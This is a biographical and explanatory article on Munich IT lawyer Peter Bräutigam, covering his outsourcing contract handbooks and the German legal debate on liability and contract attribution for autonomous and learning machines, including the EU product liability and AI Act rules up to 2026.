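# Peter Bräutigam: IT lawyer at Noerr in Munich and honorary professor in Passau

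## Legal training, Noerr and outsourcing contracts, 1994 to 2014

Peter Bräutigam is a German information technology lawyer at the commercial law firm Noerr in Munich and an honorary professor at the University of Passau in Lower Bavaria. Much of his work concerns IT outsourcing, in which a company hands its computer operations, or a business process that runs on them, to an outside provider under a long-term contract. In 2015, after about two decades of drafting and negotiating contracts, he entered the German debate on who pays when an autonomous machine, whose behaviour its user does not fix in advance, causes damage.

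Almost all the available information about Bräutigam's training comes from his employer. According to Noerr's profile page, *Peter Bräutigam*, he studied law at the University of Munich, attended a language programme in the United States and spent time at the London law firm Macfarlanes. He joined Noerr in 1994 and has stayed there since. The firm was calling him a partner by April 2015, when it quoted him in a report on its Outsourcing Day, a conference for the industry (Noerr 2015). He is a certified specialist in information technology law (Fachanwalt), a title that German bar chambers award to lawyers who have completed a course and handled a set number of cases in the field.

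Bräutigam is an honorary professor (Honorarprofessor), a title that German universities give to people whose main occupation is elsewhere, often after years of part-time teaching. The title does not come with a salaried chair, but the university expects the holder to go on giving courses. Ernst Fricke, a lawyer and journalist from Landshut, had taught media law at the Catholic University of Eichstätt-Ingolstadt since 1988, with interruptions, before it appointed him, according to the university's *Ernst Fricke neuer Honorarprofessor der KU für Medienrecht und Gerichtsberichterstattung* (2017). The University of Regensburg gave the title to Bettina Mielke, the president of a regional court, and with it a lasting teaching role in its law faculty, according to Regensburger Nachrichten's *Brücke zwischen Theorie und Praxis*. The University of Passau's *Honorary professors* lists a similar mix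 of judges, notaries and practising lawyers, and gives Noerr's Munich office as Bräutigam's address.

Only the outline of his teaching at Passau is clear. Noerr's profile gives his field as "internet law" at the top and as "media and Internet law" further down, where it adds that he lectures in IT law. The longer version also appears in Chambers' *Peter Bräutigam* (2024), a directory entry whose text he supplied himself. He was probably appointed between two editions of his outsourcing handbook. The title page of Bräutigam, Ferstl and colleagues (2009), *IT-Outsourcing*, which has a preface from March of that year, lists him as "Dr.", while that of Bräutigam, Ferstl and colleagues (2013), *IT-Outsourcing und Cloud-Computing*, with a preface from July, lists him as "Prof. Dr."

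### How an outsourcing contract divides the risk

The German market for IT outsourcing was worth roughly 8 to 10 billion euros a year, according to a brochure by another law firm, Taylor Wessing (2022). Companies outsource to save money, cut staff, buy in expertise they lack or concentrate on their core business. According to the same brochure, the drawback is that the two sides usually bind themselves for years, and the customer often depends heavily on systems it no longer runs. Noerr's mandates, listed in its *Outsourcing & Cloud*, include work for an aviation company that moved its IT infrastructure and service desk into a joint venture with a provider, and for a steel company that outsourced finance and accounting. The list does not attribute these cases to Bräutigam.

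An outsourcing contract has to work under conditions that the parties don't know when they sign it. Peter Küchler, who wrote the technical and economic part of the handbook, lists what can disrupt the service: new technology, unexpected growth, changed requirements, falling market prices, new management on either side, and a provider that cannot or will not perform (the list was already in Bräutigam and colleagues, 2009). Lawyers therefore use a modular contract. Bräutigam's chapter on drafting in the latest edition, Bräutigam, Brandt and colleagues (2019), *IT-Outsourcing und Cloud-Computing*, begins with that structure and then covers a framework agreement, schedules for the takeover of the existing operation, and schedules for the individual services with their service levels. The parties can then replace a schedule when the technology changes without reopening the rest of the contract.

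The service description sets out what the provider has to do, for example run the ordering system, back up its data every night and staff a help desk. The provider will usually charge extra for anything the description leaves out. The service level agreement sets measurable targets, such as hours of availability or the time until a technician responds, and specifies what happens if the provider misses them, often a reduction in the monthly fee. The parties should settle in the contract whether the customer can also claim damages.

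Each of these agreements consists of two matching declarations of intent (Willenserklärungen), which are statements meant to have legal effect, such as an offer or an acceptance. If the customer later orders 200 more workstations under the framework agreement, that order is also a declaration of intent.

The German Civil Code (BGB) has no contract type called "outsourcing", so lawyers classify each service under one of the existing types. Under a service contract the provider owes competent effort, under a contract for work it owes a result, and under a lease it has to keep something usable for the whole term. The classification determines the customer's remedies if the written contract does not specify them. For defective work the customer can demand repair and, if that fails, pay less. Under a lease the price falls automatically while the defect lasts, and the lessor owes damages for defects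 that existed at signing even if it was not at fault (§ 536a BGB). An ordinary service contract has no statutory price reduction. In 2006 the Federal Court of Justice classified application service providing, the supply of software over a network and a forerunner of cloud computing, mainly under the law of leases. A large outsourcing project normally contains all three types, so the handbook has a separate part on classifying its elements, which Mansur Pour Rafsendjani wrote for the 2019 edition.

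Under German contract law, a party generally has to pay damages only if it caused the damage intentionally or negligently. After a breach of contract, the provider must show that it was not at fault (§ 280 BGB). Under strict liability (Gefährdungshaftung), a party must pay for damage from a permitted but risky activity even if no one was at fault, as the keeper of a car must after a road accident. German law has no comparable rule for running a data centre, so outsourcing disputes are normally about negligence and the liability cap, the clause that limits how much one party must pay the other.

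An invented example shows how a service level and a liability cap work together. A retailer and its provider agree on 99.5% availability, measured over a month of 720 hours, which allows 3.6 hours of outage. The provider's negligence then causes the ordering system to fail for six hours, lowering availability to about 99.2% and costing the retailer 400,000 euros. The contract caps liability at 250,000 euros, so the provider pays that amount and the retailer bears the other 150,000.

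The result depends a lot on the drafting. If the parties had measured the same 99.5% over a year of 8,760 hours, the provider would have been allowed 43.8 hours of outage, and a single six-hour failure would not have missed the service level. If they had kept the monthly figure but agreed that the provider owes nothing for the first 3.6 hours of downtime, only 2.4 hours would count. Assuming the loss builds up evenly, the provider would then owe 160,000 euros, which is below the cap, and the retailer would bear 240,000. The measuring period may therefore matter more to a customer than the cap, even if the customer negotiates hard over the cap and leaves the measuring period to its technicians.

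Some liability caps are invalid, because under § 276 BGB a customer cannot release its provider in advance from liability for intent. If the provider's management had shut the system down on purpose, for example to force a price rise, the retailer could claim the full 400,000 euros. The parties may limit or exclude liability for intentional acts by the provider's employees and subcontractors (§ 278 BGB), but not in standard terms.

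The control of standard terms (§§ 305 to 310 BGB) causes more trouble in ordinary cases. Standard terms are clauses that one party has drafted for use in many contracts and presents to the other. A clause that both sides have genuinely negotiated is exempt. Even between businesses, a standard clause is void if it unreasonably disadvantages the other side, and the courts apply this rule strictly to liability. A cap that extends to gross negligence will usually fail. So will a cap for ordinary negligence if it concerns a duty on which the whole contract depends and is lower than the typical, foreseeable damage. In the example, a provider that put a cap of 250,000 euros in its standard form would be in a weak position if such outages regularly cost retailers more. The courts strike out an excessive clause entirely instead of reducing it to the permissible level. They then apply the statute,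 which contains no cap, so the provider owes 400,000 euros. Only the party that did not introduce the terms can rely on this protection. A retailer that had introduced the cap through its own purchasing conditions would be bound by it.

A lot of money can therefore depend on whether terms count as standard or negotiated. Thomas Thalhofer, who has been at the firm since 2006 and has written several texts with Bräutigam, published an article on this distinction with Stefan Wilmer in 2014, according to his Noerr profile. Bräutigam had written about standard terms in February 2007, in an article on outsourcing by public authorities for *Der Neue Kämmerer*. "Standard is not enough", as Noerr translates the title, was directed at the EVB-IT, the model terms on which German authorities buy IT services. A year earlier, he had co-written a book that draws lessons on negotiation from Hollywood films.

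The last element is exit. When the contract ends, the customer either takes the work back or passes it to a competitor of the old provider. For this it needs its data, the documentation and the software licences, and sometimes people who know the systems. The old provider has little commercial reason to help, so a careful contract obliges it from the start to keep the service running for a transitional period at a known price and to assist with the move. Without such a clause, the customer may be unable in practice to use its right to terminate.

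### The handbook on outsourcing and cloud computing

Bräutigam's main publication from these years is the handbook, which he edits. The first edition came out in 2004, and three more followed. The handbook covers the legal, technical, economic and contractual sides of the subject, with a different author for most parts.

| Edition | Parts | Bräutigam's own parts | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
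| Second, 2009 | 14 | Legal starting points (with Hartwig Grabbe); preparation, negotiation and contract management; contract drafting | Outsourcing by public authorities; offshoring |
| Third, 2013 | 15 | As in 2009, plus social administration and health care (with Alexander Brandt) and cloud computing (with Thalhofer) | Cloud computing |
| Fourth, 2019 | 16 | Preparation, negotiation and contract management; contract drafting; cloud computing (with Thalhofer) | Criminal law |

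Erich Schmidt Verlag in Berlin published the book. Noerr's profile of Bräutigam mistakenly lists C.H.Beck as the publisher. The book's imprint and the library record for Bräutigam, Brandt and colleagues both list Erich Schmidt, as does Noerr's own page on Thalhofer, under the abbreviation ESV.

The fourth edition runs to 1,480 pages. Bräutigam's part on contract drafting takes up almost 300 of them, with more than half of those on the framework agreement and about 80 on service schedules and service level agreements. The remaining parts include chapters on copyright, data protection, employment, company law and tax, and on the special rules for banks, public authorities and hospitals. Dirk Heckmann, then a professor at Passau, wrote the part on public authorities from the second edition on.

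Bräutigam's signed prefaces give some idea of how he saw his field change. In the 2013 preface to Bräutigam and colleagues, he explained why the title included cloud computing. He wrote that it resembled the older application service providing at first sight, but that the new services were highly standardised and ran on facilities partly spread across the world, which made them economically more attractive and more successful. Standardisation also changes the lawyer's job, although he does not draw this conclusion in the preface. A provider that sells the same service to thousands of customers has little reason to negotiate a liability clause with any one of them, so the legal control of standard terms becomes relevant again.

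By January 2019 regulation had become more prominent. In a work written with colleagues, Bräutigam noted that the financial supervisor BaFin had reversed what had looked like a trend towards deregulation, with new IT requirements for banks and guidance on outsourcing to cloud providers. He gave more space to an October 2017 reform of the Criminal Code. Doctors, lawyers, notaries and health insurers, who are bound by a duty of secrecy, had long risked prosecution if they stored confidential data with an outside provider. The new § 203 allowed them to do so. Bräutigam considered the change large enough to justify a separate part on criminal law, which Martin Schorn wrote.

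The same preface describes outsourcing and cloud computing as the basic technologies for digitisation and for Industry 4.0, the German name for networked manufacturing in which machines exchange data and act on it themselves. The 2019 edition also has a subchapter on artificial intelligence, which covers topics from knowledge-based systems to machine learning and superintelligence in about ten pages. Küchler wrote it as part of his technical section. The corresponding chapter of the 2013 edition had no such heading.

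## Autonomous machines and liability, 2015 and 2016

On 23 April 2015, Bräutigam spoke about the effects of artificial intelligence on the outsourcing industry at Noerr's Outsourcing Day, attended by about 100 experts from Germany and abroad. Providers of back-office services already relied on automated processes, and he saw a strong trend towards replacing human work with machines. According to Noerr, he said that "outsourcing as a whole faces a revolution" and called the legal side "absolutely new territory".

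His main concern was that customers cannot predict what a learning system will do. He asked whether the system's output could count as its user's declaration of intent, and whether the customer or the programmer is responsible for a wrong decision. On damages, he suggested that a user who cannot foresee what a machine has learned is not at fault and so "has no liability at first sight". He added that the legislature could respond with strict liability up to a maximum amount, as in road traffic law.

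### The article with Klindt and the BDI study

Bräutigam dealt with the same questions in a 2015 article written with Thomas Klindt, a partner in Noerr's Munich office who works on product liability. "Industrie 4.0, das Internet der Dinge und das Recht" ("Industry 4.0, the Internet of Things and the law") begins on page 1137 of that year's NJW, a weekly journal for all fields of German law. The Internet of Things is the network of physical objects that exchange data with one another.

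Forster and Rieder (2021) report two of the article's positions in footnotes to *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte*, an essay on whether robots could become legal persons, but do not give the reasoning behind them. Bräutigam and Klindt thought that a very high degree of autonomy could make it doubtful whether a machine's declaration can be attributed to its user. They also favoured the liability of animal keepers in § 833 BGB as a model for new legislation.

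In November 2015 Noerr and the Federation of German Industries (BDI) presented a survey of company legal departments, together with a legal opinion that BDI had commissioned from the firm. According to *Digitale Wirtschaft benötigt europäischen Rechtsrahmen* (2015), an article on experten.de, the companies wanted uniform European rules, with less new legislation and more harmonisation of existing law. They preferred to handle trade secrets, cloud computing and joint development by contract. Neither they nor Noerr's lawyers saw an immediate need for a data ownership statute. The article contains no sample size, questions or percentages, so it is hard to judge how widely companies shared these views.

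Bräutigam made an exception for fully autonomous systems, with which he said companies reached the limits of the existing legal system. The article's examples are cars in which nobody can intervene and self-learning industrial robots. Responsibility for the damage such systems cause was, in his words, "completely open" (völlig offen). The article adds, without quoting him directly, that one could consider developing the Liability Act (Haftpflichtgesetz) further to insure the new risk adequately. BDI's members build and run these machines and had an interest in hearing that little new law was necessary. Strict liability would cost them money, so on this point at least the study's findings were not simply what its sponsor would have liked to hear.

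BDI and the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (KAS), a political foundation close to Germany's Christian Democrats, presented the study in Brussels on 13 January 2016. The programme in KAS's *Industry 4.0* lists Klindt, not Bräutigam, as the speaker from Noerr. The panel also included Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who later became its rapporteur on civil liability for AI, and the head of cabinet of EU Commissioner Günther Oettinger.

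### Orders that a machine generates

Under current German law, only a human being can make a declaration of intent, whether personally or on behalf of a company. Noerr's *Artificial intelligence*, an unsigned article that does not name Bräutigam, explains why this causes problems.

Ordinary automation fits existing law. Suppose a warehouse program orders 500 screws whenever the stock falls below 100. The user set the rule and wanted orders of this kind, so each order is his declaration even if he doesn't know when the program will send it. The same holds for a refrigerator that orders milk when it runs low.

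A learning program, by contrast, might estimate demand from past sales, exchange data with the suppliers' systems and order 40,000 screws from a company the user has never heard of. No human specifically intended that order, and the program cannot have made a declaration of its own because it has no legal personality.

German lawyers have tried to apply several existing concepts to this case. Under the law of agency (§ 164 BGB), the program would act for the user as a purchasing employee acts for a company. But an agent makes its own declaration, which requires at least limited legal capacity. An agent who acts without authority is also personally liable (§ 179 BGB), and a program has no assets to pay with.

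A messenger needs no legal capacity, but it only delivers a declaration somebody else has completed, whereas the program works out the content itself. The comparison with a vending machine fails for a similar reason. The machine's operator makes a standing offer to everybody, limited to the goods in the machine and the listed prices, but a learning program stores no such finished offer.

The closest analogy is the blank form. Anyone who signs an incomplete document and lets another person fill it in is normally bound by the result, even without knowing the final content when signing. The user of an autonomous system also knowingly gives up control over the content. Noerr nevertheless has reservations about the comparison. A hacker may have caused the order. A signatory can normally claim compensation from a person who filled in the form against their agreement, but a user cannot claim it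 from a program. Consumers may not understand the risk.

These objections are weaker between businesses. The supplier sees only an order and cannot check how it came about, while the user chose the program and benefits from it. There is a good case for leaving the risk with the user, at least unless the order is so odd that the supplier should have asked about it. Lawyers have not settled on one theory. Müller (2023), in *Der Einsatz Digitaler Agenten im Rechtsverkehr*, a Berlin dissertation, devotes his longest part to the agency theory that the firm had found unconvincing. Konertz and Schönhof (2020), in *Das technische Phänomen „Künstliche Intelligenz“ im allgemeinen Zivilrecht*, note that it is still disputed whether AI creates new problems in civil law at all, and they think some legal writers overestimate what the technology can do.

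Companies that already do business with each other don't have to wait for an answer. Noerr recommends that they define in their contract exactly when an order becomes binding, describe what the system may decide on its own, and record everything it does. In the example, a clause requiring human confirmation for any order above 5,000 screws would be enough. The parties should also agree on what happens after an error, such as an order for 1,000 spare parts instead of one. The statutory right to contest a declaration made by mistake often doesn't fit such errors, because they may come from bad data or a faulty calculation somewhere in a complex system.

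Such clauses are no help to an injured person who has no contract with the machine's operator.

### Damage without fault

Under German tort law, victims bear their own losses unless a statute shifts them to somebody else, as Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ (2019), a working group of the German state justice ministries, explains. The usual reason for shifting a loss is fault. A person is negligent only if they could have foreseen and avoided the damage with due care. Bräutigam argued in April 2015 that if nobody could foresee what a machine would learn, nobody was negligent. This can apply to developers as well as users. Wendt and Oberlaender (2016) give the example of a malfunction that develops from one user's unusual behaviour. They also note that strict liability does not cover many fields of mechanical engineering.

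The gap is probably narrower than this reasoning suggests. According to the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“, an operator's duties shift as machines become more autonomous. The operator has fewer chances to make mistakes in running the machine from minute to minute, but must still choose a system that suits the task, install safety updates and react to anomalies. A company that knows its robot keeps learning has good reason to monitor it, and a court may find the company negligent if it doesn't.

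Some accidents will happen even when everybody takes proper care. German courts can make the operator pay for these only where a statute imposes strict liability, so that the people concerned know in advance that they are liable and can buy insurance. Parliament has passed such statutes for cars, aircraft, nuclear plants and medicines, among other things. Bräutigam's suggestions were therefore proposals for legislation, and within one year he was associated with three of them: road traffic law in April, § 833 in the NJW article and the Liability Act in November.

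#### The animal keeper as a model

Under § 833, sentence 1, anyone who keeps an animal must pay if it injures a person or damages property, regardless of fault. This provision was the only case of strict liability in the BGB of 1900. Like a learning machine, a dog acts in ways that its keeper has not fixed in advance, and the keeper has chosen to have it.

Sentence 2 makes an exception for domestic animals that serve the keeper's occupation, business or livelihood, such as a farmer's cow. The keeper does not have to pay if he proves that he supervised the animal with due care, or that the damage would have happened anyway. The exception does not cover pets, so the owner of a pet dog is strictly liable.

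If the exception applied to machines, the operator of a factory robot could escape liability by proving due care, because the robot serves a business, but the private owner of a robot lawnmower could not. This would be odd, since private owners usually know less about the technology and have less influence on it. Herbert Zech, a law professor in Berlin, thought in 2019 that courts could in principle apply § 833 to AI by analogy. Forster and Rieder report that he rejected the analogy because of sentence 2 and because private users cannot control AI sufficiently. His objection concerns the existing law, but it applies equally to a new statute that copies the whole section.

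A legislature could copy sentence 1 and leave out sentence 2. This would remove the privilege for businesses, but private users would still have little control. Unlike a dog, a robot also has a manufacturer, who decides how it learns and which movements it can never make. A rule that covers only the keeper leaves out the manufacturer, who can often do most to prevent the accident.

The writers Forster and Rieder cite disagree about new legislation. Olaf Sosnitza agreed with Bräutigam and Klindt. Susanne Horner and Markus Kaulartz were cautious, and Georg Borges and Malte Grützmacher were opposed. Forster and Rieder do not give the opponents' reasons. They themselves prefer to make the robot liable as an "electronic person", with compulsory insurance or a fund providing the money.

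Klindt rejected that idea in an interview in May 2016, arguing that an electronic person would have no assets. He said in Robotics Law Journal's *Professor Dr Thomas Klindt, Noerr LLP* (2016) that existing product liability law would produce reasonable results at least for the near future. This sounds calmer than Bräutigam's "completely open" mostly because the two lawyers were talking about different machines. Klindt was confident about systems that carry out algorithms written by people, however complex. For systems that learn by themselves, he could no longer find the human decision on which personal liability depends, and he again suggested looking at the liability of animal owners. He also thought that voluntary rules from industry could provide legal certainty faster than the courts.

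#### The Liability Act as a model

The Liability Act makes railway operators (§ 1) and the owners of installations for electricity, gas, vapours and liquids (§ 2) strictly liable for accidents. The forerunner of the railway rule dates from 1838. Parliament could add a section on autonomous systems. Unlike § 833, the Act has no general exception for careful businesses. It also caps compensation for personal injury under §§ 1 and 2 at 600,000 euros per person as a lump sum, or 36,000 euros a year as a pension. An insurer can calculate such a risk more easily than an unlimited one. This suits the stated aim of insuring the risk and is close to what Bräutigam had proposed in April with reference to traffic law.

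### An injured visitor

An invented case shows how much the outcome depends on the choice of liability rule. A self-learning robot in a factory moves parts between two stations. Over several weeks it develops a faster movement, and its arm swings across a marked walkway and hits a visitor, who loses 100,000 euros in medical costs and earnings. The visitor did nothing wrong. The operator had chosen a suitable robot, installed every update and checked it regularly, and nobody could have foreseen the new movement.

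Under fault liability the visitor bears the whole 100,000 euros. But if the robot's log showed three near misses in the week before and no one stopped the robot, the operator was negligent and pays everything. If a supervisor made the mistake, the company cannot defend itself by showing that it chose the supervisor carefully, because § 3 of the Liability Act makes factory operators liable for their supervisors' fault when somebody is injured.

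Under the Product Liability Act of 1989, the manufacturer pays without fault if the robot was less safe than people were entitled to expect. The visitor would argue that a robot without a fixed limit on the reach of its arm was defective from the start. If the court agrees, the manufacturer pays 100,000 euros. The manufacturer would reply that the robot was safe when it left the plant and became dangerous only through what it learned in the factory. It could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. If either defence succeeds, the visitor gets nothing.

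If the new law is modelled on § 833, the outcome depends on whether it includes the exception in sentence 2. If it does, the operator proves that it took due care, and the visitor again bears the loss. The visitor would be better off than under ordinary fault liability only if the facts are unclear, since the operator has the burden of proof. If the law copies only sentence 1, the operator pays 100,000 euros.

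Under an extended Liability Act the operator also pays 100,000 euros, because that is well below the maximum. The two rules differ for very serious injuries. If the loss were one million euros, payable as a lump sum, the operator would owe 600,000 euros under the Liability Act's present limit and the visitor would bear the remaining 400,000. Under § 833, sentence 1, the operator would owe the full million. In either case the operator might try to recover the money from the robot's manufacturer, but a liability cap in the purchase contract could limit the amount.

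### The law in December 2026

Germany has not introduced general strict liability for the operators of autonomous systems. Industry opposed it. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, argues in its position paper *Haftung für Systeme Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2020) that existing rules already cover the risks of systems such as autonomous vehicles, drones and cleaning machines. It wants liability to depend on a device's use and typical danger, not on its technology, just as a car's keeper is liable whether the engine runs on diesel, petrol or electricity.

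The state justice ministries' experts also rejected new strict liability, but for a different reason. Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“'s *Haftungsfragen der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2023) argues that AI mainly makes the causes of accidents harder to find and prove, rather than making accidents worse. The experts therefore preferred to change the rules of evidence. That helps a victim who cannot prove somebody's fault, but it would not help the visitor, because nobody was at fault in that case.

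The civil law section of the Deutscher Juristentag, a congress of German lawyers whose resolutions are not binding, came to the opposite conclusion in September 2022. It voted for strict liability for operators whose systems seriously endanger people or property. This liability would be modelled on that of car keepers and graded by sector, autonomy and risk. The proposal resembles the traffic-law idea that Bräutigam had put forward seven years earlier. Voss's report for the European Parliament had also proposed considering strict liability for high-risk AI.

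The European Commission chose other means, proposing a revised Product Liability Directive and a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022. The EU adopted the first as Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that come onto the market after that date, while the old rules still govern earlier ones. The German government approved a bill for a new Product Liability Act in December 2025. If a member state misses the deadline, its courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible.

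The directive expressly includes software as a product, which ends the dispute over whether software alone counts as one. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effects of its ability to keep learning after it is on the market. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. The manufacturer also cannot defend itself by arguing that the defect arose later if it came from software or updates under the manufacturer's control. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is at least likely. Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ had criticised the draft for extending such help with proof to all products instead of only complex ones.

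For a robot sold under the new rules, the injured visitor would have a much better claim against the manufacturer. The manufacturer's argument that the robot learned the movement only in the factory would be much weaker.

The AI Liability Directive would have covered fault-based claims, including those against operators. It provided for the disclosure of evidence and a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output, but not for strict liability. In *KI-Haftungsrichtlinie*, BDI, which had commissioned Noerr's opinion in 2015, called for an end to the negotiations and also rejected general strict liability for AI. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so in October. If the robot is not defective and its operator took due care, the visitor still bears the 100,000 euros.

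## Handbooks, editorships and AI law, 2017 to 2026

After the study with BDI, Bräutigam published on digital law mainly as an editor. In 2017 he and Daniel Rücker brought out a legal handbook on e-commerce with the Munich publisher C.H.Beck. Noerr translates its subtitle as "From Classic E-Commerce to E-Commerce 2.0". In 2021 Bräutigam co-edited a second handbook, whose subjects include devices that place orders themselves.

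### The Internet of Things handbook

The second book, *Internet of Things* (Bräutigam and Kraul, 2021), has 28 chapters and more than 1,000 pages. Bräutigam and his co-editor Torsten Kraul, a Noerr lawyer in Berlin, recruited 40 co-authors, nine of them from universities and most of the others practising lawyers. According to the preface, the idea for the book came up at a party for the publisher's 85th birthday.

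The editors establish the facts before they apply the law, as lawyers usually do. The first two parts, about 150 pages, explain what a connected device is, what companies hope to earn with it, and how mobile networks, cloud services and platforms support it. The third part covers legal questions that can come up with any such system, including data, contracts, liability, IT security, patents and competition law. The fourth covers individual industries, from cars and farming to hospitals and insurance. The editors stress the influence of EU law and say the field moves too fast for a complete account.

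Bräutigam wrote the opening chapter, which runs to about 25 pages. Roughly half of it defines the Internet of Things, starting with the device and its connection to a network, then looking at it as a bundle of technical functions and from an economic perspective. He adds that the meaning of the term keeps changing. The rest of the chapter is about unresolved legal questions. He treats the law of the Internet of Things as a cross-cutting subject (Querschnittsmaterie), one that draws on many fields of law. For example, the buyer of a connected car has a contract with the dealer and perhaps another for the software, the car collects personal data and uses a telephone network, and an accident raises questions of traffic law and product liability.

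#### Orders without a click

In the preface, Bräutigam and Kraul describe "IoT commerce" as a new stage of trade after shops, e-commerce and mobile commerce. In this stage, they write, the "autonomously acting smart device" notices a need and places an order instead of a human being. They expect this in factories as well as in private homes.

That description is commercial. Legally, the buyer must still be a human being or a company, so the chapter by Tobias Kugler and Joachim Schrey has ten pages on attributing a machine-made declaration of intent to a natural person. Bräutigam and Klindt had raised doubts about this attribution in 2015. Kugler and Schrey then discuss when such a declaration takes effect, the right to contest it, and the clauses companies can agree on beforehand.

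The moment matters because a buyer can withdraw an order only until it reaches the seller (§ 130 BGB). Traditionally, a letter dropped into an office letterbox at night counts as arriving the next morning, when somebody can be expected to read it. Suppose an office coffee machine orders 50 kilos of beans at 2 a.m. and the supplier's computer confirms the order a second later. Under the traditional rule, the buyer could still withdraw the order at 6 a.m. It is more convincing to say that the order arrived at 2 a.m., when the computer was ready to process it, and that the contract has existed since then, because the supplier chose to let its system accept orders at night.

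A buyer that lawfully contests an order must still compensate the supplier for relying on it (§ 122 BGB). For example, a buyer's system might order 1,000 spare parts at 20 euros each instead of one. If the buyer can contest the order and the supplier has already spent 600 euros on packing and freight, the buyer owes that amount instead of the 20,000 euros.

Consumers have more protection, which makes it harder to sell them automatic ordering. Under § 312j BGB an online shop must show the price and the main features of the goods immediately before the order, and the order button must make clear that clicking it commits the customer to pay. Otherwise there is no binding contract. In January 2019 the Higher Regional Court of Munich held that Amazon's Dash Button broke these rules. The Dash Button was a small household device that reordered one product, such as detergent, when pressed. It carried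 no such wording, and customers did not see the price before they pressed it. Mansur Pour Rafsendjani included these buttons in his chapter on retail.

When a washing machine orders detergent by itself, nobody even presses a button. The seller could show the price and the labelled button once, when the customer sets up the machine, but the price may have changed by the time the machine places an order. Consumers can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, so a mistaken detergent order does little harm. This right does not cover food that spoils quickly, so it would not help the owner of a refrigerator that orders too much milk.

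#### Liability and artificial intelligence

Steffen Burrer wrote the chapter on liability, which has about 18 pages on manufacturers and about three on operators and users. The headings for operators include the Liability Act, in connection with the "intelligent factory", and the liability of car keepers. These are two of the three models for strict liability from 2015; the third, the animal keeper, does not appear in any heading.

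Besides the Product Liability Act, Burrer covers the manufacturer's liability in tort, which German judges have developed over decades. The manufacturer is liable only if it was at fault, but it has to prove that it was not. The Federal Court of Justice introduced this rule in 1968, in a case about a farmer's hens killed by a contaminated fowl pest vaccine. Manufacturers must also monitor their products after the sale and warn customers about dangers. This duty is important for machines that learn. If several factories report that a robot has begun to swing its arm more widely, its manufacturer can no longer say that the movement was unforeseeable. A manufacturer that receives data from its robots over the internet may even have to notice the problem before its customers do.

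The victim still has to prove what happened, and Burrer devotes a separate part to court procedure. The most useful evidence is often a log that the manufacturer or operator holds. German law has no general pre-trial discovery like that in the United States, although a court can order a party to produce particular documents (§ 142 of the Code of Civil Procedure). The log may contain trade secrets, and the other side may argue that somebody has altered it. Burrer covers the protection of secrets and the value of data packets as evidence.

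Michael Denga of Humboldt University in Berlin wrote the chapter on artificial intelligence. He introduces the technology, then covers contracts, liability and intellectual property. His headings on liability cover the providers of AI, manufacturers and their suppliers, and the burden of proof. The last part covers computer-generated works and inventions. German copyright protects only personal intellectual creations (§ 2 of the Copyright Act), so a text or picture that a program produces without human creative input has no copyright.

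Some of the industry chapters also concern AI. In his chapter on smart factories, David Bomhard considers software that gives instructions to workers in light of human dignity, the employer's right to give instructions, and data protection. Such software's decisions affect employees, whereas the debate of 2015 was mostly about customers, suppliers and accident victims.

### Compliance, a collection of statutes and an article on software

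In 2021 and 2022 Noerr published a two-part study on digital compliance, the measures a company takes to keep its use of data and technology legal. The firm's profile lists Bräutigam and Habbe as the study's authors and Dirk Heckmann of the Technical University of Munich as their partner. Heckmann, a contributor to Bräutigam's outsourcing handbook, had also written the IT security chapter of the Internet of Things book with Anne Paschke. In it they describe insecurity as the normal state of IT.

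Managers need compliance partly to protect themselves. Under § 130 of the Act on Regulatory Offences, they can be fined if they fail to supervise the business properly and someone in it then breaks the law. For a company that introduces AI, proper supervision would include knowing which systems its employees use and what data they enter.

The next book, *Digitalrecht* ("Digital Law"), was a collection of statutes, which is useful because Germany has no single digital code. Moritz Hennemann's *Publikationsverzeichnis* (2025) lists it as a 1,444-page work with introductions to the texts, published by Nomos in 2023. Bräutigam edited it with Hennemann, Michael Beurskens, Kai von Lewinski, Thomas Riehm and Meinhard Schröder, with the participation of the Institute for the Law of the Digital Society at Passau.

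Bräutigam also wrote an article for NJW's 75th anniversary issue in 2022. The firm's profile gives the article's title in English as "The Legal Emancipation of Software".

### The EU AI Act

In 2022 Bräutigam gave a talk on the draft EU AI Act at CCW, a congress and trade fair for customer service in Berlin. The European Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021. The draft was relevant to call centres because it would require companies to tell customers when they were dealing with an AI system. It had no special rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind today's chatbots. The Council and the European Parliament added such rules during the negotiations.

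The Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Since February 2025 it has banned certain practices, such as social scoring and some forms of manipulation. Since August 2025 providers of general-purpose models have had to document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The duty to identify chatbots followed in August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 added a ban, starting on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce fake nude pictures of real people or images of child sexual abuse.

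The same amendment postponed the strictest requirements, those for high-risk systems. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and logs, and make human oversight possible. These requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas, such as the selection of job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts.

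These are mostly duties towards public authorities, which can impose fines. The Act itself gives accident victims no claim for damages. A victim in Germany might rely on § 823(2) BGB, under which anyone who culpably breaks a law that protects other people must pay for the resulting damage. Lawyers disagree about which provisions of the Act protect individuals in this sense.

### Journals and professional bodies

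Bräutigam's positions bring him into contact with publishers, other IT lawyers and data protection specialists. The following list comes from his Noerr profile.

| Body | What it does | His post |
|---|---|---|
| NJW | Weekly law journal | Co-editor |
| *Computer und Recht* | Journal for IT law | Member of the editorial advisory board |
| German Society for Law and Information Technology (DGRI) | Association of lawyers and IT specialists; holds conferences and offers conciliation in IT disputes | Board member |
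| IT law group of the German Bar Association (DAVIT) | Network and training for lawyers in the field | Member of the executive committee |
| Stiftung Datenschutz | Federal foundation for information and debate on data protection; no supervisory powers | Vice-chairman of the administrative board |
| International Technology Law Association (ITechLaw) | International network of technology lawyers | Co-chair of the Cyber Crime Committee, formerly its vice-chair |

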